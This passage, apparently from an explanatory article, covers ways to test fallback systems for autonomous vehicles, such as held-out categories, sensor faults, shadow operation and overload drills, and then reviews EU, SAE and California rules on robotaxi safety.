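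The first method is to remove one category from the training data, retrain the model and send the missing category through the whole system, including the fallback. Developers should repeat this with several categories, because a detector that easily spots one missing category may do no better than guessing on another. Even success with ten categories is weak evidence that the system will handle one the developers did not anticipate, because they can only test categories they thought of.

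Developers can also inject sensor faults. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, worn mountings that vibrate, and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. The temperature mix-up is a good test because it can be hard to detect. A reading of 35 means a hot day in Celsius and a nearly freezing one in Fahrenheit. Both are plausible, so a detector given only this number has no basis for flagging it, and the car could treat an icy road as a warm one. Comparing the reading with a second thermometer or a weather report would reveal the fault.

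In shadow operation, the new system receives real inputs but has no control, while a person or an older system makes the decisions. This gives developers ordinary data from the place of use and a realistic count of flags per hour, which they need to plan the staffing. It is poor at revealing rare events, though. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in 100,000 miles on average. The chance that it never occurs in a 50,000-mile test is

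$$e^{-50{,}000/100{,}000}=e^{-0.5}\approx 61\%$$

Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so it would meet a situation that arises once every 100,000 miles about 40 times a week. Shadow operation also can't create a backlog, because no car waits in the road for an answer.

An overload drill covers that gap. Developers replay a day's requests at fifty times the normal rate, then repeat it with half the staff or without a network. Ten minutes would expose the problem in the invented fleet. The drill should include real operators, who get tired and make mistakes, and someone should call the emergency hotline while they are busy. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for plans covering lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads, all of which a company can rehearse without knowing what will cause them.

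A drill also has to test the operators' advice. According to Senator Markey's office, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article doesn't require such plans. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk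 because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, a level 4 car must reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that this term should include a minimum requirement for any such stop. He would arguably classify a car that just pauses in a busy lane while it waits for advice as level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

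California's rules are more concrete. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect later. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes of being ordered to. Before they can offer a commercial service with ordinary cars, they must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. They must also prepare a safety case that covers their operations as well as the vehicles. An overload drill could test whether a company meets both time limits. The 53-minute wait in December was 106 times the 30-second limit.

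A second California law, SB 1246, penalises companies whose cars block emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes. It also requires them to provide local technicians and to tell the authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure. It takes effect on 1 July 2028, two and a half years after the blackout.

California can already restrict a company that has shown itself unprepared. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026) in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem with roadworks. Mayor Lurie would like the rule everywhere to be "Prove it before you deploy it", according to Hatlestad (2026) in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*.
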